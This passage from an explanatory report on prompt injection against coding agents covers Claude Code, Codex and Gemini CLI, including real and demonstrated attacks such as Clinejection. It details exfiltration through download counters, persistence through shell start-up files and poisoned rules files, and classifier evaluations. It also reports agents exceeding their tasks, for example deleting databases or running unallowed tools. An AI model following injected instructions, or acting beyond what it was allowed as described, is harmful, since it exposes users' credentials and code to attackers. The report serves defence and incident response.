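which is one character of a typical key. A 100-character key therefore takes about 100 requests. At one request a second, the agent would finish in less than two minutes. A code base of 100,000 lines with 40 characters each would take

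100,000 × 40 = 4,000,000 requests

or about 46 days at the same speed. The channel is fast enough for a credential and hopeless for a large body of code. But this protects the code less than it seems to, because an attacker who has stolen a token for the code platform can simply download the private repository from there.

The model also has to spell out the key correctly. If it got each character right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a whole 100-character key right in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An attacker could have the agent repeat the requests to correct errors, but the model or the user might notice.

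GitLab's copy of the advisory, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), dated 17 June, credits the finding to the security company Novee. Novee researcher Elad Meged, who had been testing the automated GitHub workflow for Claude Code, explained the full attack at the Black Hat security conference in August. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed bash from the workflow after an earlier finding, but Meged still got secrets out, eventually through the download counts. An agent can therefore leak a key without a shell, although a shell makes it much easier.

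Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. MITRE's record lists a medium severity score of 6.0 out of 10, and CISA listed no known exploitation on 23 June. The score seems fair for an attack that first requires a successful prompt injection, but the design mistake is common. Anthropic had approved a domain for reading, but every request also sends some information, and on a site where anyone can publish, that information may reach the attacker.

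### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the conditions behind such thefts the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs data to steal, a way to instruct the agent, and a way to receive the data, so removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft.

Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily trick" an agent that combined all three parts of the trifecta. That claim is now too strong for the most resistant models, such as Claude Fable 5, on which Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks almost never worked. The trifecta is still a good test of whether theft is possible, but not of how likely it is.

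With most tools, a user can check the three conditions one at a time. A calendar tool supplies private data, and a search tool supplies strangers' text. Bash tends to supply both private data and outward communication unless the harness restricts it. Codex normally denies shell commands network access, while Claude Code leaves them unrestricted until the user switches on the sandbox. Without such limits, the first cloned repository or web search supplies the third condition, untrusted content. Willison advises users to avoid combining all three. Someone who needs both bash and outside code can follow this advice only by restricting which files or addresses the shell can reach.

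The trifecta also leaves out attacks that steal nothing. When jqwik's maintainer told agents to delete the tool's tests and code, an agent needed only to read the instruction and have permission to delete files, not private data or a network connection. Sabotage can also work without either. Injected text might lead Ana's agent to remove a check on dates from the library, and Ana might then publish the change herself without noticing.

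Huang's *Coding Agent Security* lists incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which agents deleted databases or merged malicious code, though an agent can also delete a database by mistake. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) treats accidental damage and prompt injection as two separate safety problems. An injected order to delete files belongs to both, and a network block would not stop it. To assess these harms, it helps to know what the agent can change and whether the user can restore it. Git can restore committed code if a clean copy of the history survives elsewhere, but it cannot restore a production database that nobody backed up.

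### How an attacker keeps control

An injected command can make other commands run later, usually by adding them to a shell start-up file, such as .bashrc or .zshrc in the home folder. The shell executes this file whenever the user opens a terminal. Developers use these files for shortcuts and environment variables, and many are so long that an extra line is easy to miss. If the injected command had added a line to one of these files that creates hello.txt, hello.txt would reappear whenever Ana deleted it and opened a new terminal.

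An attacker can also put commands in other parts of the operating system, including scheduled jobs and background services. In Darktrace's demonstration, a system service launched Claude Code, so the attacker did not have to wait for the developer to start it. An attacker can also add their own SSH key to the machine's list of accepted keys, which lets them log in later if the machine allows remote logins.

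Coding agents add their own settings to the list. An attacker who can edit the user's settings can add a hook or a local MCP server. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found that a hostile project's settings could run commands in Claude Code and send the user's Anthropic API key to an attacker. They worked with Anthropic on the flaws before publishing. An attacker who already has a shell doesn't need a flaw to misuse the same settings, because the user's account normally has permission to change them. Changes to the list of pre-approved commands are harder to spot than a new hook, because they run nothing themselves and only remove a confirmation step from a later session.

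An attacker can also leave plain text for the model to read in later sessions. Many harnesses save notes from one session and load them in the next, which vendors call memory, and some load a personal rules file from the home folder in every project. Suppose the injected command had copied the hello.txt instruction into Ana's personal rules file. Even if she deleted the date library and started an unrelated project, the instruction would be in the context before her first request. It would also carry more authority than before, because the harness would present it as Ana's own guidance.

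Meged demonstrated this change of status in an automated workflow that ran Codex in two passes. During the first pass, he got malicious instructions into agents.md in the workspace both passes shared. The second pass, which had more privileges, loaded the file as trusted guidance. OpenAI responded by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs, according to Witts. On a team, an ordinary commit can have a similar effect. If Ana commits a poisoned rules file, her colleagues' agents will load it after the next pull.

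Planted text is less reliable for the attacker than a line in .bashrc, because the model has to follow it again each time. It is also harder to detect, because a virus scanner is unlikely to flag a Markdown file that recommends a setup step.

### Cleaning up

Deleting the injected text removes the trigger but doesn't undo what the command did. A program that the command started may still be running, changes to start-up files and settings remain, and the attacker keeps any data already taken. The text may also survive in a saved conversation, and resuming that conversation puts it back into the context.

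If a hostile command has run, or may have, the user should:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network and stop the agent, along with any programs it started. Closing the terminal window may leave some of them running.
2. Keep a copy of the agent's transcript and the shell history for the investigation. They show which commands the agent issued, but if one of these ran a script, they may not show what the script did.
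3. From a different, clean machine, revoke every credential that the account could read: API keys, SSH keys, cloud and registry tokens, and passwords in environment variables or project files. Log out of all browser sessions as well. Creating a new key is not enough if the old one still works.
4. Check the online accounts behind those credentials for logins, access keys, connected apps, commits, workflow files and package releases that nobody on the team recognises. An attacker may have used a stolen token to create a second one, which can survive when the user revokes the first.
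5. On the affected machine, inspect the shell start-up files, scheduled jobs, background services, accepted SSH keys and Git settings. Do the same for the agent's hooks, MCP servers, plugins, pre-approved commands, memory and rules files, in the home folder as well as in each project.
6. Reinstall the agent and its extensions from the vendor's official source. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace carried a backdoored copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, as *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports, so a familiar name in a marketplace is not proof of a clean copy.

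The user should revoke credentials before creating replacements on the affected machine, because a program still hidden there could steal the new ones too. The user should revoke every credential the account could read, even if the transcript doesn't show it being read. A key can be copied in seconds, and stealing it through a name lookup or download counter leaves no upload to find.

How much of the machine the user needs to rebuild depends on what ran. If the transcript shows one simple command, such as the one that created hello.txt, the user can undo it by hand. If the command downloaded and executed a program, nobody can be sure of finding everything that program changed, so wiping the machine is safer than searching it. The user should then restore documents and code from backups made before the attack, and review any rules files and settings before copying them back.

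## Does a confirmation step stop the attack?

Ana could have refused the command that created hello.txt if the harness had required her approval first. Her decision would have depended on what the confirmation prompt showed her and whether she was still reading such prompts by then. Coding agents differ widely in how often they require approval, and in 2026 both Claude Code and Codex gained a mode in which another model approves or rejects actions in the user's place.

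### Permission modes

A permission mode determines which actions an agent can take without asking. The main choices for shell commands are similar in both products, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* and documentation from OpenAI:

| Who decides whether a command runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for most commands that do more than read | Manual | "untrusted" approval policy |
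| The user, but only when a command needs to leave the sandbox | Manual, with the sandbox set to allow commands automatically | default for projects under version control |
| Another model | auto mode | Auto-review |
| Nobody: the harness refuses whatever it would have asked about | dontAsk | "never" approval policy, with the sandbox on |
| Nobody: the command runs | bypassPermissions | full access |

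In Claude Code's acceptEdits mode, the agent can also edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking. In plan mode, it explores the project and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the source until the user approves.

A hostile repository cannot select Claude Code's loosest permission modes for its user, because Claude Code ignores requests for auto mode or bypassPermissions in a project's own settings files.

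### Lists of allowed commands

Users can reduce the number of prompts by allowing some commands in advance. In Claude Code, a rule is a pattern that the harness compares with the text of the command, and an asterisk stands for any text. Rules that forbid a command override rules that require a prompt, which override rules that allow it. If a line chains several commands, each needs permission.

An allowlist is weak because a familiar program can do things the user doesn't expect. `find` normally searches for files, but some of its options delete them or start other programs. Anthropic's Claude Code therefore requires confirmation for those options in Manual mode, even if a general rule allows `find`. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` is far broader than it looks, because a Python program can do anything the user can.

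Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line tool had written a rule allowing some shell command. It says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for Python, Node.js or similar interpreters, which allow nearly as much. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command starting with `python`, and that one had allowed Codex to start a second Codex with no approvals.

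Lists of forbidden commands fail in the opposite way, because different commands can have the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. For instance, a rule against the usual deletion command doesn't prevent a Python program from deleting the same file. Anthropic tells users not to treat these rules as a security boundary around a program and recommends a sandbox instead.

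### What the prompt shows

Anthropic's documentation shows a typical confirmation prompt, with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a question about whether to proceed. The user can say yes, say yes and not be asked again about commands that begin the same way, switch to auto mode, or refuse.

Suppose Ana sees this prompt, and the date library's test file contains the line that creates hello.txt. The prompt looks the same as it would for a clean test file, so she would have to open the file to find the line. If she chooses the second answer, the harness saves a rule for `npm test` that still applies after a later pull changes the tests. Zhong and colleagues make the same point about `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 reports.

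Long commands pose a different problem because they are fully visible but hard to read. In one of their examples, the user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex requested approval for a line that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched the file for the result. The command was harmless, but a user had to know shell syntax well to be sure. The harness is also least able to judge the longest commands. In Manual mode, Claude Code always asks about commands of more than 10,000 characters because its own analysis cannot parse them, and few people could parse them either.

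Some actions, such as file edits, are easier to present, and many harnesses show the old and new text side by side. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) and found that most approval prompts instead show a raw command on a single line.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that asks the user about a command's effects. If a build script tries to read the user's SSH key, YoloFS blocks the read and asks about that file, whatever command started the script. It keeps changes to files in a separate area until the user accepts them, so it needs fewer prompts. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less. A prompt about an SSH key seems a much better use of a person's attention than one about `npm test`, although YoloFS covers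 only files, and network connections need other defences.

### How carefully people read

Better confirmation prompts help only if people read them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secrets. Of them, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet or outside tools and 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files.

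Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. The figure was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The researchers recruited partly through social media and relied on self-reports, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

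Usage data from Claude Code fits the survey. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. That number alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they are willing to say no when they have something substantive to evaluate. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, which avoids the prompts altogether.

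Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission decisions. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that a harness should not treat it as a lasting preference. The "don't ask again" option treats approval as a lasting preference when the user most wants the questions to stop.

Asking for confirmation only when an action looks suspicious may not be enough, because users can still approve the action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned task. One group was asked to approve every action, another was asked only about actions that a model had flagged, and a third wrote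 standing rules in advance. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but according to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, people explicitly approved most of the overreach at runtime, and the standing rules blocked even less than the other two arrangements.

### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most plans. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

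When the model proposes an action in auto mode, the harness works through these steps:

1. It applies the user's rules. Narrow permissions remain in force, but auto mode ignores those broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule for every `python` command.
2. It lets most read-only actions and edits in the project folder go ahead.
3. It sends nearly everything else to an action classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons about the action at greater length before deciding.
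4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

By default, the classifier blocks commands that download and immediately execute code, send sensitive data outside the project's trusted services, or irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. It also has to determine what the user authorised. For example, a request to clean up old branches does not authorise deleting them from a shared server.

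The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md and most of the agent's tool calls, but not tool output or the agent's own explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that withholding tool output prevents malicious text in it from influencing the classifier. If a file tells the agent to upload passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't see the file, but it does see an upload that the user never requested. However, it sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel. A separate injection probe checks the tool output.

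In Anthropic's March tests, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 tool calls by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The 17% figure is the most realistic of the three, but it rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could be from under 10% to about 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user.

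Codex's Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, keeps the sandbox as the main limit. A second Codex agent reviews only the actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, usually because they cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode, but they go to the reviewer instead, which approves 713. After the seven refusals, Codex finds another way four times and stops to ask the user three times.

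Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this reviewer can see relevant tool output, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. That gives it more evidence about why the agent proposed an action, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 99.3% of injected actions that ran remote code, stole secrets or uploaded data. The figure was 90.2% with destructive deletion and data tampering included, though OpenAI considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. OpenAI's red-teaming also found that the reviewer approved some commands it should have refused.

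### No successes in 720 attempts

The strongest published result for auto mode comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing. Anthropic published these attack success rates, as shares of attempts:

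| Models and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypassPermissions | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts, so all 720 were apparently run against each model.

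Zero successes do not mean a success rate of zero. If an attack succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 0.42% if all 720 runs count as independent, and 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios do. The ten runs of each scenario are not fully independent, because a model that recognises an attack once will probably recognise it again. The appropriate bound for each Claude model therefore lies somewhere between these two figures, and it applies only to attacks similar to those in the test.

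The evaluation reveals little about the classifier, because attacks almost never succeeded against the Claude models even in bypassPermissions without additional safeguards. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop. If the average success rate covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Codex results are better evidence that a reviewing mode can help, since successful attacks fell by about two-thirds compared with full access. Part of that drop may be due to the sandbox, which full access also removes.

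Anthropic's comparison with Codex has several limitations. Both products used browser tools from Trajectory Labs instead of the vendors' own, which have additional safeguards. Auto-review examines a call to an outside tool only if the tool's annotations or the user's settings require approval, so some browser actions may have run unreviewed. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published. However, GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, and Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, which does not obviously favour Anthropic.

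In August 2026, however, the prompt injection researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to run an attacker's code under auto mode. He says the attack works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Willison later accepted a reader's objection that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website.

Both results can therefore be true. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of injected instructions redirected the agent. The August result concerned another route to a hostile command, much as CIPR's poisoned tests did not depend on the model following injected instructions. An average over 72 prepared scenarios estimates how a product handles attacks of that kind, but an attacker needs only one method that works and can keep looking until they find it. Likewise, a high success rate for one selected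 attack does not show that auto mode usually fails.

### The case for replacing a tired user

A classifier that some attacks can defeat may still be safer than the person it replaces. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, which uses a classifier in place of the person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Testers also became less careful as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

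The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers on their own machines might do better, but they would have to do much better to reach 89%. The more serious limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to disguise them. In a separate pilot with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

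Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work.

Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results and notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. In March, Anthropic took a more modest position than its August announcement might suggest, describing auto mode as a large improvement for people who bypass permissions but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every prompt.

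Users can combine the two approaches. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and a rule can force a prompt for selected commands, such as `git push`, even in auto mode. Ana is more likely to read these prompts if she gets three a day rather than a hundred.

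## What happens when agents run unattended on public repositories?

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for continuous integration, the practice of automatically testing every change to a project. The maintainers write a workflow, a file that lists steps and the event that starts them, such as a new issue, a pull request or a fixed time each night. When the event occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, to carry out the steps. Some jobs need passwords, for instance to publish a release, and GitHub supplies these as secrets. It also gives each job a token, a temporary key to the repository, with permissions that the workflow can set.

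Some projects now run agents in these workflows to review pull requests or to triage issues by labelling them and writing a first reply. If the maintainers of Ana's date library use an agent for triage, a stranger can start the runner by opening an issue. The issue enters the agent's context, and the agent chooses which commands to run. Nobody is there to answer a confirmation prompt, so the harness must either refuse commands that would normally need confirmation or run them without it.

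An attacker who plants text in a README has to wait for somebody's agent to open it. Here the attacker starts the agent by posting the issue, and can post another if the first one fails. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A public repository's workflow file usually reveals the agent's prompt and tools, so an attacker can copy the setup and revise an injection in private until it works. This avoids the attention that a hundred strange issues on the original repository would attract.

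### Clinejection, a real attack

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers celebrated five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 triaged new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it, and the agent could use bash. Adnan Khan (2026), writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, found that a stranger could get from there to Cline's publishing credentials. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed how somebody else did it first:

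1. On 28 January 2026, an account called glthub-actions, with an L where the reader expects an I, opened an issue. Its title told the agent to install a helper tool before going on with the triage.
2. The agent installed the package from the attacker's copy of the repository. An installation script in the package then downloaded and ran a program.
3. The program poisoned the build cache, a store of downloaded files that saves later jobs from fetching them again. It first overfilled the cache so that GitHub deleted the legitimate entries, and then put altered ones in their place.
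4. Cline's nightly release job restored the altered files. They ran the attacker's code next to the publishing credentials and sent those out.
5. On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, somebody used the stolen token for npm to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. One added line installed OpenClaw, the agent with a browser and a shell, on the user's machine.

The tampered version was available for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected is unknown, since automated builds and repeated installations also count as downloads. The editor extensions, which account for most of Cline's users, were not tampered with.

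Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the addition as harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. Likhith considers it dangerous because OpenClaw runs in the background with broad access to the machine and stays there after the user removes Cline. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected only versions before 2026.1.29, and in mid-February the package installed the latest version. Users probably escaped serious harm, but only because the intruder did not add something worse.

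#### The maintainers' response

Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email on 1 January, 27 days before the attack. Three further attempts to reach Cline also failed, and he published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it checked showed no active tokens, although the stolen one still worked.

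The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had valid Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything. Six days later, somebody used the token Cline had missed to publish the tampered package. Cline has since called its response time unacceptable. It removed the triage agents, stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and replaced long-lived npm tokens with proof of identity that each release job obtains. Staff must now also test that revoked credentials no longer work.

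#### How certain is the agent's part?

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder stole the token, and Khan was not sure that the intruder got in through the triage workflow. The evidence that they did is still strong. Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive, and its title pointed to a package with a script that would download and run a program. Khan found failures in the nightly release jobs from 31 January to 3 February that match the traces of a known cache-poisoning tool. The record of the agent's run is missing, as is the program it would have downloaded.

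Bargury thinks the intruder copied the injection from Khan's test repository, which was public while Khan waited for an answer. He suspects the intruder was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point, because the payload was mild and the same account had attacked a New Relic test repository the day before. The New Relic attack didn't need a model, because the repository's workflow pasted a branch name into a shell command. Neither Cline nor its users had agreed to the test.

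#### What the model did and what the workflow allowed

The model mistakenly installed a stranger's package because an issue title presented it as a requirement. Opus 4.5 did this every time in Khan's tests on a copy of the repository. The workflow made the mistake easier because it pasted the title into the prompt, so the model received the attacker's words as part of its assignment. Training a model to rank tool output below the user's request gives little protection against text that arrives in the request.

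Everything after the installation followed from the workflow's design. The job's token could read the code but not change it. That limit was sensible, but it failed because GitHub lets any workflow on the main branch write to the shared cache. Cline had also given its nightly builds separate credentials, but these were as powerful as the ones for ordinary releases, because the extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher and both kinds of release used the same npm package. Cline concludes that giving a shell to an agent that reads strangers' issues is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". That overstates how reliably a model obeys instructions in an issue, but it is the right assumption for deciding what the job may access.

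### Claude Code Action, a researcher's demonstration

Cline had used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's package for running Claude Code in GitHub workflows. On 12 January 2026, before the attack on Cline, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security had reported a flaw in the action. RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the action normally accepts requests only from people with write access to the repository. Its check let bot accounts through regardless of their permissions, so an outsider could get past it.

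The rest of the demonstration depended on the model. RyotaK wrote an issue description that looked like an error message followed by commands for recovering from it. Claude treated the text as a failed read and ran the commands, which printed the runner's environment variables. It then copied the values into the public issue. They included credentials that a workflow uses to prove its identity to Anthropic's server, which in return issues a token that can be used to change the repository's code.

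Anthropic's own repository for the action ran a similar workflow. An attacker could therefore have altered the action and reached the projects that use it, except those that pin it to a fixed version. RyotaK made a test commit to show that the flaw gave write access. Anthropic fixed the check in four days, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that hardening continued through the spring.

RyotaK's other finding concerned a setting that lets anyone start the agent. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and advised using it only in jobs with very few permissions, such as labelling issues. But Anthropic's example workflow for triage switched it on, and many projects copied the example. Permission to edit issues turned out to be enough for a larger attack:

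1. A stranger's issue leads the triage agent to reveal its token, which can edit any issue in the repository.
2. The attacker waits until a maintainer writes an issue that calls on Claude for some other job.
3. The attacker edits the maintainer's issue before the second agent reads it.
4. That agent has access to the more powerful credentials, and it treats the altered text as the maintainer's request.

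The second workflow's check correctly confirmed that a maintainer had started the agent, but it didn't establish who had written the text. Anthropic now has the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. Anthropic also stopped publishing a summary of each run by default and removed secrets from the environment of programs the agent starts.

Microsoft found that this removal covered bash but not Claude Code's file-reading tool, which an agent could still use to get the project's Anthropic API key. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128. Other protections may be no stronger, since RyotaK has reported around 50 flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker bypass its permission system and run commands.

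### CVE-2026-12537 in Gemini CLI

A flaw in Google's Gemini CLI received the highest severity score. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates it 10.0 out of 10, and Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists its later identifier, CVE-2026-12537. Google published the advisory and a fix on 24 April 2026, more than three months before the research appeared at Black Hat. The advisory covers two faults in the harness, only one of which involves the model.

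When Gemini CLI ran without a user, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it. If a workflow opened a stranger's pull request, the stranger's settings could run a command. Novee, whose researcher Elad Meged found the flaw, says the command ran "before the agent's sandbox even initialized" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). As with the start-up flaws in coding agents on laptops, the attack didn't require the model to follow any injected instructions.

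The other fault was in a mode called yolo, which approves every tool call. A workflow could list the few commands its agent needed, but in yolo mode the harness ignored the list, so a triage agent meant to run only `echo`, which prints text, could run any command. An attacker still had to fool the model, but the list should have limited the damage if that happened.

A score of 10.0 means that an outsider could take complete control of the system without an account or a user's help. The score does not measure how often a model follows an injected instruction. The flaw affected only unattended runs, so someone using Gemini CLI interactively was not exposed.

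#### Two demonstrations of what the agent could reach

In *My Agentic Trust Issues*, Lisichkin (2026) tested the yolo fault on google/draco, a public Google repository. An injected issue led Gemini to publicly post the job's environment variables, including an API key. Lisichkin's team at Pillar Security immediately blanked the issue and told Google. According to Lisichkin, the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, and this injection worked because it never mentioned secrets.

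The larger target was Gemini CLI's own repository. Its maintainers had deliberately kept the repository token out of the agent's environment, but an earlier step had saved the same token to a file the agent could read. An attacker with the token could not change code directly, but could start another workflow that had permission to do so and choose which code that workflow ran. Lisichkin showed that this led to full write access.

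For this second test, Pillar used its own copy of the workflows and relaxed the system prompt so that the model would cooperate. The test is good evidence of what a fooled agent could have done, but it doesn't show how hard the agent was to fool. Lisichkin answers that a system prompt is not a security boundary, which is a good reason to fix the permissions even without a measured success rate.

Google's April fix did not fully take effect in Google's own workflows. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an attempt to extract a cloud credential from the Gemini CLI triage job using only its two allowed tools, one for reading files and one for printing text. The model reproduced about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long but failed to reproduce the rest. During these tests, the agent unexpectedly ran Python, which was not on its list of allowed tools.

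The workflow had put its list of allowed tools under an old setting name, `coreTools`. The new version of Gemini CLI read only `tools.core`, so it ignored the list without a warning and allowed every tool by default, including the shell. With a shell, the model no longer had to copy the credential accurately itself. In a copy of the workflow, again with a relaxed system prompt, one command sent the whole credential file to Pillar's server. The credential belonged to an account that could act as any other service account in the same Google Cloud project, including one that could edit almost everything in it.

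Google said the project was a sandbox created for triage. But Google's official setup script gave the same excessive permission to other organisations that followed the instructions, and their projects may have held more. Pillar reported the chain on 11 June, and Google had fixed the main problem by 17 June. When a harness does not recognise a security setting, it is safer for it to stop with an error than to run without the restriction.

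### The August research on three vendors

Meged presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at Black Hat in August 2026. Witts reports that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own repository in the default configuration, so the flaws are hard to blame on careless users. These were all demonstrations, and the vendors have patched every flaw.

In each product, one component marked something as safe, and a later component relied on that mark to take a more powerful action. The poisoned agents.md file in Codex and the Hugging Face download counters, recorded as CVE-2026-54316, both fit this pattern. Before turning to the counters, Meged had bypassed Claude Code's checks on shell commands and then, without using bash, extracted secrets through file-reading commands that needed no approval. The model and the harness shared the fault, because the model had to follow planted text and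 the harness had to give that text, or the resulting command, more authority than it deserved.

### The record of real attacks

Cline is the only one of these cases in which an intruder used an agent in a build pipeline and users received a tampered product. RyotaK writes that attackers exploited variants of the triage misconfiguration before June 2026, but his timeline includes only Cline's. Attackers could have exploited the flaws found in Claude Code Action, Gemini CLI and Codex, but there is no sign that anyone did before the fixes.

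The Miasma worm of May 2026 was also a real attack. Reports connect it with 73 disabled Microsoft repositories and 37 malicious Python packages. These figures alone don't show whether it was a prompt injection attack, in which an agent helped spread the worm by following injected text. A worm can also spread through stolen publishing tokens and tampered packages with no model involved.

### Settings that would have broken each chain

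Each entry below would have stopped the chain, in the form the attacker or researcher used, at one of its steps:

| Chain | Who may start the agent | What the job can reach | What the job can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, real attack | only people with write access | no shared cache in the job that holds publishing credentials | no shell for the triage agent |
| Claude Code Action, demonstration | no bots, which is now the default | no permission to request an identity token | no tool for editing issues |
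| Gemini CLI in April, demonstration | only known contributors | no repository token saved to disk | no permission to start other workflows |
| Gemini CLI in June, demonstration | only known contributors | no cloud login | no right to act as other cloud accounts |

Restricting who may start the agent is the simplest of these measures. It suits an agent that writes code at a maintainer's request but works poorly for triage, which is meant to handle strangers' issues. It also fails when a maintainer asks the agent to look at something a stranger wrote.

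For triage, the secrets matter more. GitHub's standard step for copying a repository to the runner saves the token to disk by default, so blanking it in the agent's environment is not enough. Lisichkin recommends setting `persist-credentials: false` for any job that handles untrusted text. The harness also needs a key for its model provider, which is hard to avoid. Using a separate key with a low spending limit at least limits the money lost if it is stolen.

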